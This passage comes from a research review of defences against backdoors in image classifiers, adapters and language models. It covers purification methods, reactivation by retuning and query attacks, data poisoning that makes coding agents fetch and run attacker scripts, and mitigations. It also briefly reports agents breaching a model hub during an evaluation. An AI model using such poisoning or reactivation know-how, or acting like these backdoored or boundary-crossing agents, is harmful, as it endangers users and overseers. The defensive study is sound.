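Entanglement can't fully explain the results, though. BadNets uses a plain patch, and its attack success rate rose from 0% to 58.1%, even though the 2026 paper lists it among the backdoors that PAM resists. Min's team had measured 1.5% for BadNets at the same poisoning rate. On Tiny-ImageNet, retuning raised the success rate of WaNet, which slightly warps the image, from 5.3% to 97.8%.

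Differences in set-up may explain some of this. Min's team set *ρ* to 0.9 for BadNets and 0.5 for Blended, but an owner who doesn't know the backdoor can't match *ρ* to it. They report that results change little once *ρ* is above 0.3, and suggest choosing it by watching clean accuracy. The numbers of ordinary images that the two papers report in the retuning data also differ by a factor of a hundred. That may be an error in the later paper, but if it isn't, the later test was much harsher.

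### BI-BAU: making the network forget

BI-BAU (Blind Inversion-Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning) relies on catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a network to lose an earlier skill when it learns a new one. The more similar the two tasks are, the more the network forgets. Zhu and colleagues therefore treat purification as a third task, after ordinary classification and the backdoor. The new task should resemble the backdoor task as closely as possible, but with the opposite aim, and have as little as possible in common with ordinary classification.

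They derive this from a linear approximation, in which the change in the network's output for an image *x* equals the gradient ∇*f*(*x*) multiplied by the change in the weights. Call the clean weights *θ*_c, the backdoored ones *θ*_b and the purified ones *θ*_u. Purification should leave the outputs on ordinary images alone and cancel what the backdoor did:

∇*f*(*x*)·(*θ*_u − *θ*_b) = 0 for ordinary images *x*

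*θ*_u − *θ*_b = −(*θ*_b − *θ*_c)

The paper calls these conditions necessary, but strictly the second is only sufficient, because two different sets of weights can give the same outputs on triggered images.

An owner doesn't have the clean weights and so can't simply subtract the backdoor. BI-BAU works through images instead. It looks for altered images that the backdoored network gives the target label *t*, but that a clean network would still label correctly:

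*f*_b(*x̃*) = *t* and *f*_c(*x̃*) = *y*

Real triggered images have both properties. An ordinary adversarial example may also fool the clean network, and training against it would do less to remove the backdoor.

BI-BAU also lacks the clean network *f*_c, so it uses the network it is purifying as a stand-in and alternates between two steps. First it searches for altered images that fool the original backdoored network while keeping the features the stand-in recognises. Then it trains the stand-in to label those images correctly, penalising changes to weights that matter for ordinary images. As the stand-in gets cleaner, the altered images should become better imitations of triggered ones. The untargeted version accepts any wrong label from the backdoored network instead of requiring *t*.

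The team also switched parts of the method on and off, which tests the principle more directly than a comparison with other defences. These are averages over four backdoors:

| Version | ASR after purification | ASR after retuning | ASR after query attack | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 5.3% | 65.7% | 32.8% | 85.1% |
| With terms that protect ordinary features | 10.2% | 74.6% | 41.0% | 87.1% |
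| With terms that aim at the backdoor | 3.0% | 6.8% | 2.9% | 80.8% |
| With both (BI-BAU) | 1.6% | 5.5% | 2.1% | 84.2% |

Aiming at the backdoor clearly provides the resistance to reactivation, and protecting ordinary features recovers most of the accuracy that this costs.

### How close does BI-BAU come to the ideal?

The paper describes BI-BAU as closely approximating exact purification, since the averages after retuning are 12.5% for BI-BAU and 10.0% for exact purification. That comparison depends heavily on Refool, a backdoor that retuning brought back to 70.8% after exact purification. Without Refool, the averages after retuning are 12.6% for BI-BAU and 3.3% for exact purification. BI-BAU did far better on Refool than exact purification, the supposed ideal, so exact purification is a useful yardstick but not an upper limit on what a defence can do.

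BI-BAU's results also vary across datasets and networks. The vision transformer (ViT) in the table is the image part of CLIP, which the team adapted to CIFAR-10.

| Network and dataset | PAM, retuned | PAM, query attack | BI-BAU, retuned | BI-BAU, query attack | Clean accuracy, before and after BI-BAU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 45.2% | 30.7% | 12.5% | 5.8% | 90.3% → 84.2% |
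| VGG19, GTSRB | 31.9% | 0.0% | 4.7% | 3.1% | 96.8% → 92.2% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet | 64.6% | 37.5% | 31.9% | 7.4% | 47.8% → 36.3% |
| ViT, CIFAR-10 | – | – | 19.3% | 10.3% | 95.2% → 87.1% |

The method works less well on Tiny-ImageNet. Retuning brought Narcissus back to 66.7% and SIG to 96.7%, although SIG was one of the backdoors that purification had not suppressed there. The targeted version did much better, averaging 13.5% after retuning, but an owner can use it only if they know the attacker's label.

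To choose BI-BAU's settings, the owner may also need to know what kind of backdoor the model contains. A setting called *k* controls how strongly BI-BAU favours ordinary features over imitating the backdoor. The team used 0.8 for most backdoors, 0.4 for Refool, and 0.2 for SIG, Narcissus and the two Adap attacks. They also changed the learning rate and weakened one of the penalties for the entangled backdoors. The published averages therefore rely on settings chosen with knowledge of the backdoor. An owner who suspects a downloaded model could use the most aggressive settings every time, but clean accuracy falls as *k* gets smaller.

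### What it costs in accuracy

On CIFAR-10, BI-BAU reduced average clean accuracy by 6.1 percentage points, raising the error rate on ordinary images from 9.7% to 15.8%. On Tiny-ImageNet, the number of ordinary images the network classified correctly fell by almost a quarter. The paper quotes smaller losses of 4.3 and 7.4 points, which come from separate experiments on eight backdoors.

An attacker can design a backdoor so that removing it lowers clean accuracy even more. The team strengthened Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch by mixing the backdoor's features with those of the target category. BI-BAU still kept ASR down to 7.7% after retuning and 5.1% after the query attack, but clean accuracy fell from 92.4% to 74.8%. An owner who can get another model would probably do better to discard this one.

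Some loss of accuracy seems hard to avoid, since even exact purification lowered it by 3.0 points on CIFAR-10. But a large loss doesn't guarantee protection. PAM reduced accuracy more than BI-BAU in that comparison and resisted both attacks less well, while SAU reduced it almost as much and resisted retuning worst of all. The team considers BI-BAU's loss justified by the threat of reactivation. Whether an owner should agree depends on how likely such an attack is and how much each ordinary mistake harms them.

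### Adding noise to the inputs

An owner can also add random noise to every input without changing the network. The noise hides the small score differences that a query search relies on. Zhu, Liang and Wu tried this against their own attack in 2024 and said that noise limits it.

Noise doesn't look like a practical defence. At the largest noise level tested, accuracy on clean images had fallen to about 67% to 70%, while more than 56% of attacks still succeeded. Noise is also unlikely to do much against retuning, which makes the original trigger work again.

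### Adapters and vision-language models

BI-BAU has versions for image classifiers and CLIP, but the paper leaves language models to later work. Two other 2026 papers propose defences for larger models.

Fu and Gao follow their single-direction projection with a stronger defence, Dual-Subspace Erasure (DSE), which removes six of the LoRA adapter's eight directions in a single step, from both of its matrices:

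*B*′ = (*I* − *UU*ᵀ)*B* and *A*′ = *A*(*I* − *QQ*ᵀ)

The columns of *U* and *Q* are the six directions, on the output and input side respectively, in which the adapter responds most strongly to an added phrase. As before, the owner doesn't need to know the trigger.

DSE leaves six empty slots. An extended version, DSE-BA, fills them with directions from an adapter known to be benign, after removing any overlap with the two directions that remain. Fu and Gao then trained each model on the same five poisoned examples and measured ASR after every pass:

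| Starting point | After one pass | After two passes | After three passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model without an adapter | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Benign adapter (1,000 examples) | 0% | 41.7% | 100% |
| DSE | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| DSE-BA, benign reference from 1,000 examples | 0% | 25.0% | 100% |
| DSE-BA, benign reference from 100 examples | 0% | 66.7% | 100% |

DSE removes the advantage that the old backdoor gave an attacker, so the model is about as easy to poison as one that never had a backdoor. A defence that only removes things from the model probably can't do much better, because even the base model learns the behaviour in two passes.

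The 25% that makes DSE-BA look stronger comes from the 12-prompt benchmark. With 50 prompts and three runs, ASR after the second pass was 43.3%, almost the same as the 42.0% for the benign adapter alone, so the extra resistance seems to come from the benign adapter. An owner who already has a benign adapter for the same task could use that instead, unless the two directions DSE-BA keeps from the suspect adapter provide skills that the benign one lacks. By the third pass, ASR was back at 100% in every case.

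The results are also weaker outside the main test. In InternLM2.5-1.8B, a different language model, ASR after DSE returned to 100% in the first pass. When the trigger was a style of sentence or a combination of two clauses, DSE-BA withstood one pass but not two.

Removing directions can also damage a harmless adapter. Fu and Gao applied their milder single-direction projection to an adapter trained to give short replies. The average reply grew from 56 to 119 characters, most of the way back to the base model's 141. They recommend screening adapters first instead of purifying all of them.

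OrthoPurify, which Yang and colleagues built for vision-language models, seems to do less damage, and it needs only 64 clean examples and less than a minute of computation. Ordinary performance mostly stayed about the same across the 24 combinations of model, task and backdoor in the main experiments, but one LLaVA model's score on questions about images fell from 70.2 to 61.4. A LLaVA model that had never been backdoored also dropped, from 71.0 to 66.9.

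The team also tested attackers who know about the defence and train the backdoor to stay close to the benign directions. With the default threshold, which removes only directions more than 50° from their benign counterparts, ASR stayed above 91% for every such backdoor that still worked. Lowering the threshold to 20° reduced ASR to 0%, but also lowered a captioning score that started near 120 by up to about nine points. Yang's team suggests lowering the threshold for as long as performance on clean data holds up.

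Neither Yang's team nor Fu and Gao tried to reactivate the backdoor in a purified model by altering the model's input. Their evidence on reactivation, including the slower return of backdoors after OrthoPurify, therefore covers only attackers who can change the weights.

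## Which attackers are realistic for deployed systems?

BI-BAU lowers an image classifier's accuracy by about six points, and an owner should accept that only if someone could plausibly reactivate the backdoor. Who could do so depends mostly on how the owner deploys the model:

| Deployment | Who can change the weights | Who can read the weights | What queries return | What limits outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
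| Closed model behind an interface | The provider's staff, and intruders in its systems | The same people | Text or labels, sometimes with probabilities | Fees, rate limits and monitoring |
| Fine-tuning service | The provider and, for their own version, the customer | The provider | The same, from the customised version | Screening of training data, and a separate version for each customer |
| Downloaded open model | Its publisher, anyone who republishes a copy, and the company that runs it | Everyone for the public file, only the company for its private changes | Whatever the company chooses | Nothing for the public file, the company's own limits for its service |
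| Third-party adapter | Its author, and the company that installs it | Everyone, if the adapter is public | Whatever the company chooses | The same as for a downloaded model |
| Model on the user's device | The maker, through updates, and anyone who controls the device | In many cases, a skilled user | What the app shows, or everything if the user extracts the model | Technical protection on the device |

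Services differ a lot within each row. One image classifier may return a probability for every label, while another returns only "approved" or "rejected".

If a company purifies a model it downloaded and keeps the purified version private, outsiders can read only the original file. If it publishes the purified model so that others can benefit, it also gives attackers the weights they need to read for their attack.

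Encryption doesn't fully protect a model on a phone, because the phone has to decrypt the file to run it. The maker also can't count queries that someone makes offline. Most of the evidence on reactivation comes from small image classifiers, which are the kind of model that fits on phones.

### Is it unrealistic to change the weights?

Min and colleagues think a real attacker usually can't change the target's weights. This is a strong argument when the attacker is an outsider and the deployed model is closed. Wang, Lu and Li (2026) don't dispute it, even though they study direct weight editing. They found in *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* that general-purpose language models can plant backdoors in other networks, but they explicitly don't assume that a public query interface gives anyone the necessary write access.

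Insiders and intruders may also be able to change the weights of models that a company develops itself. According to Microsoft, a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system could give an attacker write access (Pogorelec (2026), *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*). *Becoming the trainer* (Hawkins) describes IBM research on stealing and poisoning models inside commercial training platforms. The research used poisoning to run code on the platform rather than to plant a trigger, but someone who can replace a model file for one purpose can probably do it for the other.

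The argument is much weaker before release, because anyone can upload an altered copy of an open model. Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lazare, veni foras* that people who run AI agents on their own hardware often use a quantised, fine-tuned or merged version from a public hub instead of the original release. Their method, Lazarus, is the small direct weight edit in Microsoft's sleeper-agent example. In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) had AI agents make similar direct edits to vision-language models for less than $30 per model. Skill and computing power are therefore becoming less of an obstacle, and the remaining obstacle is getting access to a file that other people will use.

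Sometimes an attacker can get their copy of a model used without persuading anyone to choose it. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that software may still fetch a model by name after its owner has deleted or transferred it, so someone else can take over the name and supply a different model. The flaw affected Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, Google's Vertex AI and thousands of open-source projects.

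However, all this evidence is about planting backdoors, and retuning needs write access later. Suppose a company downloads a backdoored model for screening images, purifies it, and runs it on its own servers. The uploader could change the weights before the download, but not after the purification. To retune the purified model, they would have to break into the company's systems, supply an adapter that the company installs, or get poisoned examples into its next round of fine-tuning.

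Of these attackers, only someone who contributes a few training examples has an obvious reason to reactivate the old backdoor instead of planting a new one. So although attackers who can change the weights can be realistic, there is reason to doubt that many of them would bother with retuning.

### How would a backdoor get in?

Besides uploading a model or an adapter, an attacker can try to get poisoned text or images into someone else's training data. Minnich and colleagues warn that either route can let an attacker run code remotely through a coding agent. *Kerkoporta* (2026) describes a backdoor planted in coding agents through LoRA training and tested in three agent programs, including Claude Code and Codex.

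The best-known result on poisoning comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, where 250 documents were enough to install a backdoor. They contained about 420,000 tokens, roughly the length of three or four novels, and made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which gives these figures, adds that 100 documents were generally too few. It also cautions against reading too much into the result, because the backdoor only made the model produce gibberish and the largest model, at 13 billion parameters, was much smaller than frontier models. An attacker who wants an agent to steal data may need far more than 250 documents.

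Hu and colleagues provide better evidence on harmful behaviour. Their attacker contributes text to the pretraining data and knows nothing about the model, the rest of the data or the later training. The backdoor makes an agent run a command that downloads and executes the attacker's script. With 0.1% of the data poisoned and an ordinary-looking file path as the trigger, these were the results after all the clean training stages:

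| Model size | Triggered prompts on which at least one of 32 attempts ran the command |
|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 51.9% |
| 4 billion parameters | 92.7% |

Larger models were more vulnerable. This is worrying, but Hu's team tested only three sizes, up to four billion parameters, which is a weak basis for predictions about frontier models. The models trained on 100 billion tokens, so poisoning 0.1% took 100 million tokens, about 240 times as many as in the 250 documents used for the gibberish backdoor. When the team lowered the share to 0.0005%, about 500,000 tokens, the largest model still ran the command at least occasionally.

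The experiment also skips the work of getting poisoned documents into the training data. Hu and colleagues inserted them directly into FineWeb, a collection of web text that its makers had already filtered. A real attacker would have to publish the documents online, get a crawler to collect them and get them past the developer's filters. The share that would get through is unknown, so we can't tell how many documents an attacker would have to publish.

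Fine-tuning datasets are smaller and may be easier to influence. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* cites a 2025 study in which about 20 poisoned samples in a dataset of 450,000 planted a backdoor in a code model, and warns that a single compromised repository can be enough. Some developers train agents on recordings of other agents using live websites, so the people who run those sites might be able to poison the training data.

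For images, *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats, puts the cost of poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M at about $60. This web-scale dataset has about 400 million captioned images, so 0.01% is about 40,000. The backdoored CLIP models in the reactivation experiments needed only 1,500 poisoned pairs, but these made up 0.3% of a much smaller dataset. Whether 40,000 would be enough in LAION-400M depends on whether the number of poisoned pairs or their share of the dataset matters more for this kind of model. For language models, the evidence suggests that the number matters more.

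### Is the query-only attacker realistic?

Zhu and colleagues (2026) write that their query-only setting "closely reflects practical deployment scenarios". In one sense it does, since most people can reach a deployed model only by sending it inputs. But the experiments give the attacker several things that an ordinary customer doesn't have:

| What the experiments grant | Who has it in practice |
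|---|---|
| The planted trigger | Whoever planted the backdoor, and anyone they told |
| Hundreds of triggered images | Anyone who has the trigger and can apply it to new images |
| Scores for every label | Customers of some classifiers, but rarely users of a language model |
| Up to 10,000 queries per image, or no limit | Someone who can pay for them and whom nobody stops |
| Exact control over every pixel | Someone who uploads files to a service that leaves them unaltered |
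| A small image classifier as the target | People who attack small, specialised systems |

The realistic query-only attacker is probably the person who planted the backdoor or someone working with them, because almost no one else would know the trigger. An ordinary customer of a purified classifier doesn't know that it ever had a backdoor, and research on finding triggers suggests they are unlikely to discover the trigger through queries.

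The query budget is harder to judge. The maximum of ten million queries in the 2024 experiments would take almost 12 days at ten per second and cost $10,000 at a hypothetical price of a tenth of a cent each. Some attackers could afford that. Detection is probably a bigger obstacle, because long runs of nearly identical pictures are conspicuous. The experiments didn't include monitoring for such patterns, so they don't show how much of the search an attacker could finish before a provider intervened.

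Content moderation fits the query-only attacker best. In one of Dabholkar and colleagues' scenarios, a company screens images with a backdoored vision-language model, and the attacker can submit pictures but can't control the company's text instructions to the model. Someone who wants to get a banned picture past the filter benefits directly when the model misclassifies it. They can also learn the model's decision by checking whether the picture appears on the site. But this gives them only a label, and nobody has published a test of reactivating a purified backdoor from labels alone. The attacker may also lose their account after failed attempts.

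A car that reads road signs is a popular example but a poor fit. The attacker would normally have to alter a physical sign, which the car's camera captures from changing distances and in changing light. The reactivation experiments altered digital images directly, and their small, precise changes might not survive these differences in distance and light.

An attacker who targets an AI agent may never query it. Hu and colleagues' file-path trigger can appear in the victim's own work without anyone sending it. This makes a working backdoor more dangerous, because the attacker needs no access to the deployed agent. It also makes a silenced backdoor harder to reactivate through the input, because the attacker can't adjust text they don't supply.

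The most plausible reactivation attack on a deployed classifier seems to be a transfer attack by someone who uploaded the backdoored model and kept a copy. They can prepare the input on their copy, so they don't need to query the target until they use that input.

Even this attacker has a reason to reactivate the backdoor only if the model's owner has silenced it. An owner with good evidence of a backdoor would often choose another model, and an owner who suspects nothing may never purify the model, so the original trigger would probably still work. That leaves owners who purify as a precaution, owners who purify because they can't replace the model, and owners whose ordinary training happens to silence the backdoor. It is unclear how many such owners there are, but they are surely a minority of those who run downloaded models.

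### Have attackers done this outside research?

Pogorelec reports that Microsoft has not observed attackers using Lazarus, as does Kobie (2026) in *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*. Both articles rely on Microsoft and appeared within two days of its announcement on 10 November 2026, so they provide little evidence of whether anyone will use the technique now that it is public.

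The closest thing to a real case is a 2023 demonstration that Zeng and colleagues describe. Researchers at Mithril Security edited GPT-J-6B, an open language model, to state a particular falsehood, and uploaded it to Hugging Face. The edited model performed normally on standard benchmarks. This showed that an altered model could be hosted on a public hub without looking suspicious, but the researchers uploaded it to make a point about security.

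Attackers have tried to poison deployed models. Kaspersky's *Trojans in AI models* mentions attempts on Gmail's spam filter, in which attackers marked tens of thousands of spam emails as legitimate so that more spam would reach inboxes. But they wanted to make the filter worse in general, not to plant a behaviour that a trigger would activate.

Other real attacks have targeted the software around AI models:

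- In June 2026, an attacker used a compromised contributor account to add configuration files to a Microsoft code repository. The files ran code when a developer opened the repository in an AI coding tool. GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories within hours, according to the security company StepSecurity.
- In August 2026, Microsoft (2026) described the compromise of a LiteLLM gateway, a program that passes requests from applications to model providers. The intruder could run commands in a place that gave access to keys and routing settings.
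- In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's production infrastructure during an internal security evaluation, as Zeng and colleagues recount. That doesn't mean anyone altered a model there, but it does show that a model hub's systems can be breached.

None of these incidents involved a learned trigger in a model's weights, let alone a backdoor reactivated after purification. This may be partly because attackers have easier options. A planted configuration file runs as soon as a developer opens the project, while a backdoor has to survive training, reach a victim and then be triggered.

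The lack of a documented case is only partly reassuring, because a well-made backdoor has no visible effect until someone uses it. Even then, a victim whose agent runs a malicious command might blame a prompt injection (hidden instructions in something the agent read) and never examine the weights.

### Are researchers studying the wrong backdoors?

Hughes and colleagues argue that much of the research on backdoors does not match the threats that matter. One reason they give is that experimenters usually plant backdoors with fine-tuning that takes little compute, which damages the model in ways a developer would notice. In their own experiments, backdoored models were easier to trick into harmful answers by ordinary means. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, changed by between −7.5 and +10 points. A developer might never release such a model, in which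 case a defence against its backdoor would not protect any users.

The complaint seems fair for many fine-tuned language models, but it largely doesn't apply to the pretraining experiments by Hu and colleagues. Their poisoned four-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean one. Without the trigger, poisoned models produced the malicious command in at most 0.06% of replies. The backdoored image classifiers in the reactivation studies also lose little accuracy, but it is hard to say how far results from small classifiers apply to the systems people worry about most.

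Hughes and colleagues also object to the assumption that a very specific phrase triggers a very specific behaviour. Models are getting better at working out their circumstances, such as whether someone is testing them, so a future backdoor might respond to any sign that the model is in real use, leaving no fixed phrase to find. This objection applies fully to the published reactivation experiments, which all use a planted trigger and measure how often it works. If thousands of different situations could set off the backdoor, it is unclear what retuning on "a few triggered examples" would mean.

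They also claim that nobody can defend against a good backdoor without knowing what the attacker wants. Models already contain countless harmless conditional behaviours, such as replying in Spanish to the words "Respond Spanish:", and a general search for triggers would turn up many of them. That is a real problem for auditors, but the claim goes too far. In Bulut's experiments, an auditor that knew only what the fine-tuning was supposed to do still identified most of the redirects in fully fine-tuned models.

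They still argue for testing on simple backdoors, because a defence that fails on these will probably fail on sophisticated ones too. But a defence that stops a simple backdoor, such as a checkerboard patch, may still be useless against a subtler one.

A similar argument supports testing defences against attackers who are stronger than the owner expects, as Zhu and colleagues (2026) do when they retune their purified models. A defence that withstands an attacker with the weights and real triggered images probably has some margin if the weights leak or query attacks improve. But more access doesn't guarantee a harsher test. For one of the backdoors that BI-BAU had purified, the query-based attack did better than retuning. A strong test also doesn't show that such an attacker exists, so an owner who gives up accuracy to pass it may be protecting against an attack that nobody can carry out on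 their system.

### Taking away access instead of the backdoor

Some measures work without finding or removing a backdoor, because they stop the attacker from reaching the model or limit what a backdoored model can do.

A publisher can digitally sign a model file with a secret key, which lets anyone who downloads the file check that it hasn't changed since. This would expose an altered copy passed off as the original. It would also help when an attacker takes over a model's name, if the software checks for the original publisher's key rather than accepting any valid signature. The signature should cover the whole model package, because Kaspersky describes attacks that alter the sequence of computations stored with a model without interfering with its training.

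A signature doesn't show that the model was safe when the publisher signed it. The model may already have contained a backdoor that came from poisoned training data or that the publisher planted. Purification changes the weights, which invalidates the original signature, so an owner who purifies a model should sign the result and check that signature every time the model loads. An intruder who retunes the stored file would then also need the owner's key.

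Ordinary malware scanning can miss a backdoor in a model's weights. In February 2026, Microsoft distinguished malicious code in a model file from poisoned weights, which contain no such code but encode a learned response to a trigger.

Provenance records document where a model came from and how it has been changed since. Zeng and colleagues want model hubs to display this information, along with any audit results, before a download starts. They also warn users not to treat popularity as evidence of safety. If the record identifies the base model, users can compare its weights with those of the model they downloaded. Ordinary fine-tuning changes many weights, whereas an edit like Lazarus changes a few weight vectors by a large amount.

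Without a clean model for comparison, a detector built by an AI agent caught 91.4% of the Lazarus models and wrongly flagged 9.7% of the others. At that rate, it would raise about 970 false alarms on a hub with 10,000 clean models. Dabholkar and colleagues report that an AI agent flagged every model they had altered and no unaltered ones, but they used only a handful of models.

These audits look for traces of direct edits, which a backdoor trained into a model may not leave. Comparing a model with its base also fails if the base is poisoned, as in Hu's pretraining experiments, because both models then contain the backdoor.

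Protecting weights from theft and protecting them from tampering are separate problems, though companies often think first of theft. Banerjee, in an essay on protecting the integrity of AI systems, notes that someone with access to the training data can compromise a model without leaving obvious traces in it. That person never has to steal the weights. Secrecy still hinders attackers who need to read the weights. To guard against tampering, an owner needs to control who can change the data, the training code and the stored model, and to log every change.

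Hiding scores or capping the number of queries has a narrower effect, because it hinders a query search but not a transfer attack.

For AI agents, limiting the damage a backdoor can do may be the most broadly useful measure. Zeng and colleagues recommend keeping credentials and production systems out of an agent's reach unless it needs them, logging its commands and network connections, and having someone approve consequential actions. Microsoft, according to Pogorelec, also advises running code the agent writes in isolated environments and restricting outgoing network traffic. Hu's backdoor depends on fetching a script from the attacker's server. An agent that can connect only to approved addresses could not fetch it, whether the backdoor was new, old or reactivated, and even if nobody knew about the backdoor.

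Such limits make agents less useful, and people who have to approve hundreds of commands may stop reading them. The limits also do less for a classifier, which only gives answers. If a moderation model labels a banned picture as safe, no permission setting will correct it. The owner would need a second check that doesn't share the backdoor, such as an independently trained model or a person who reviews a sample of the approved pictures.
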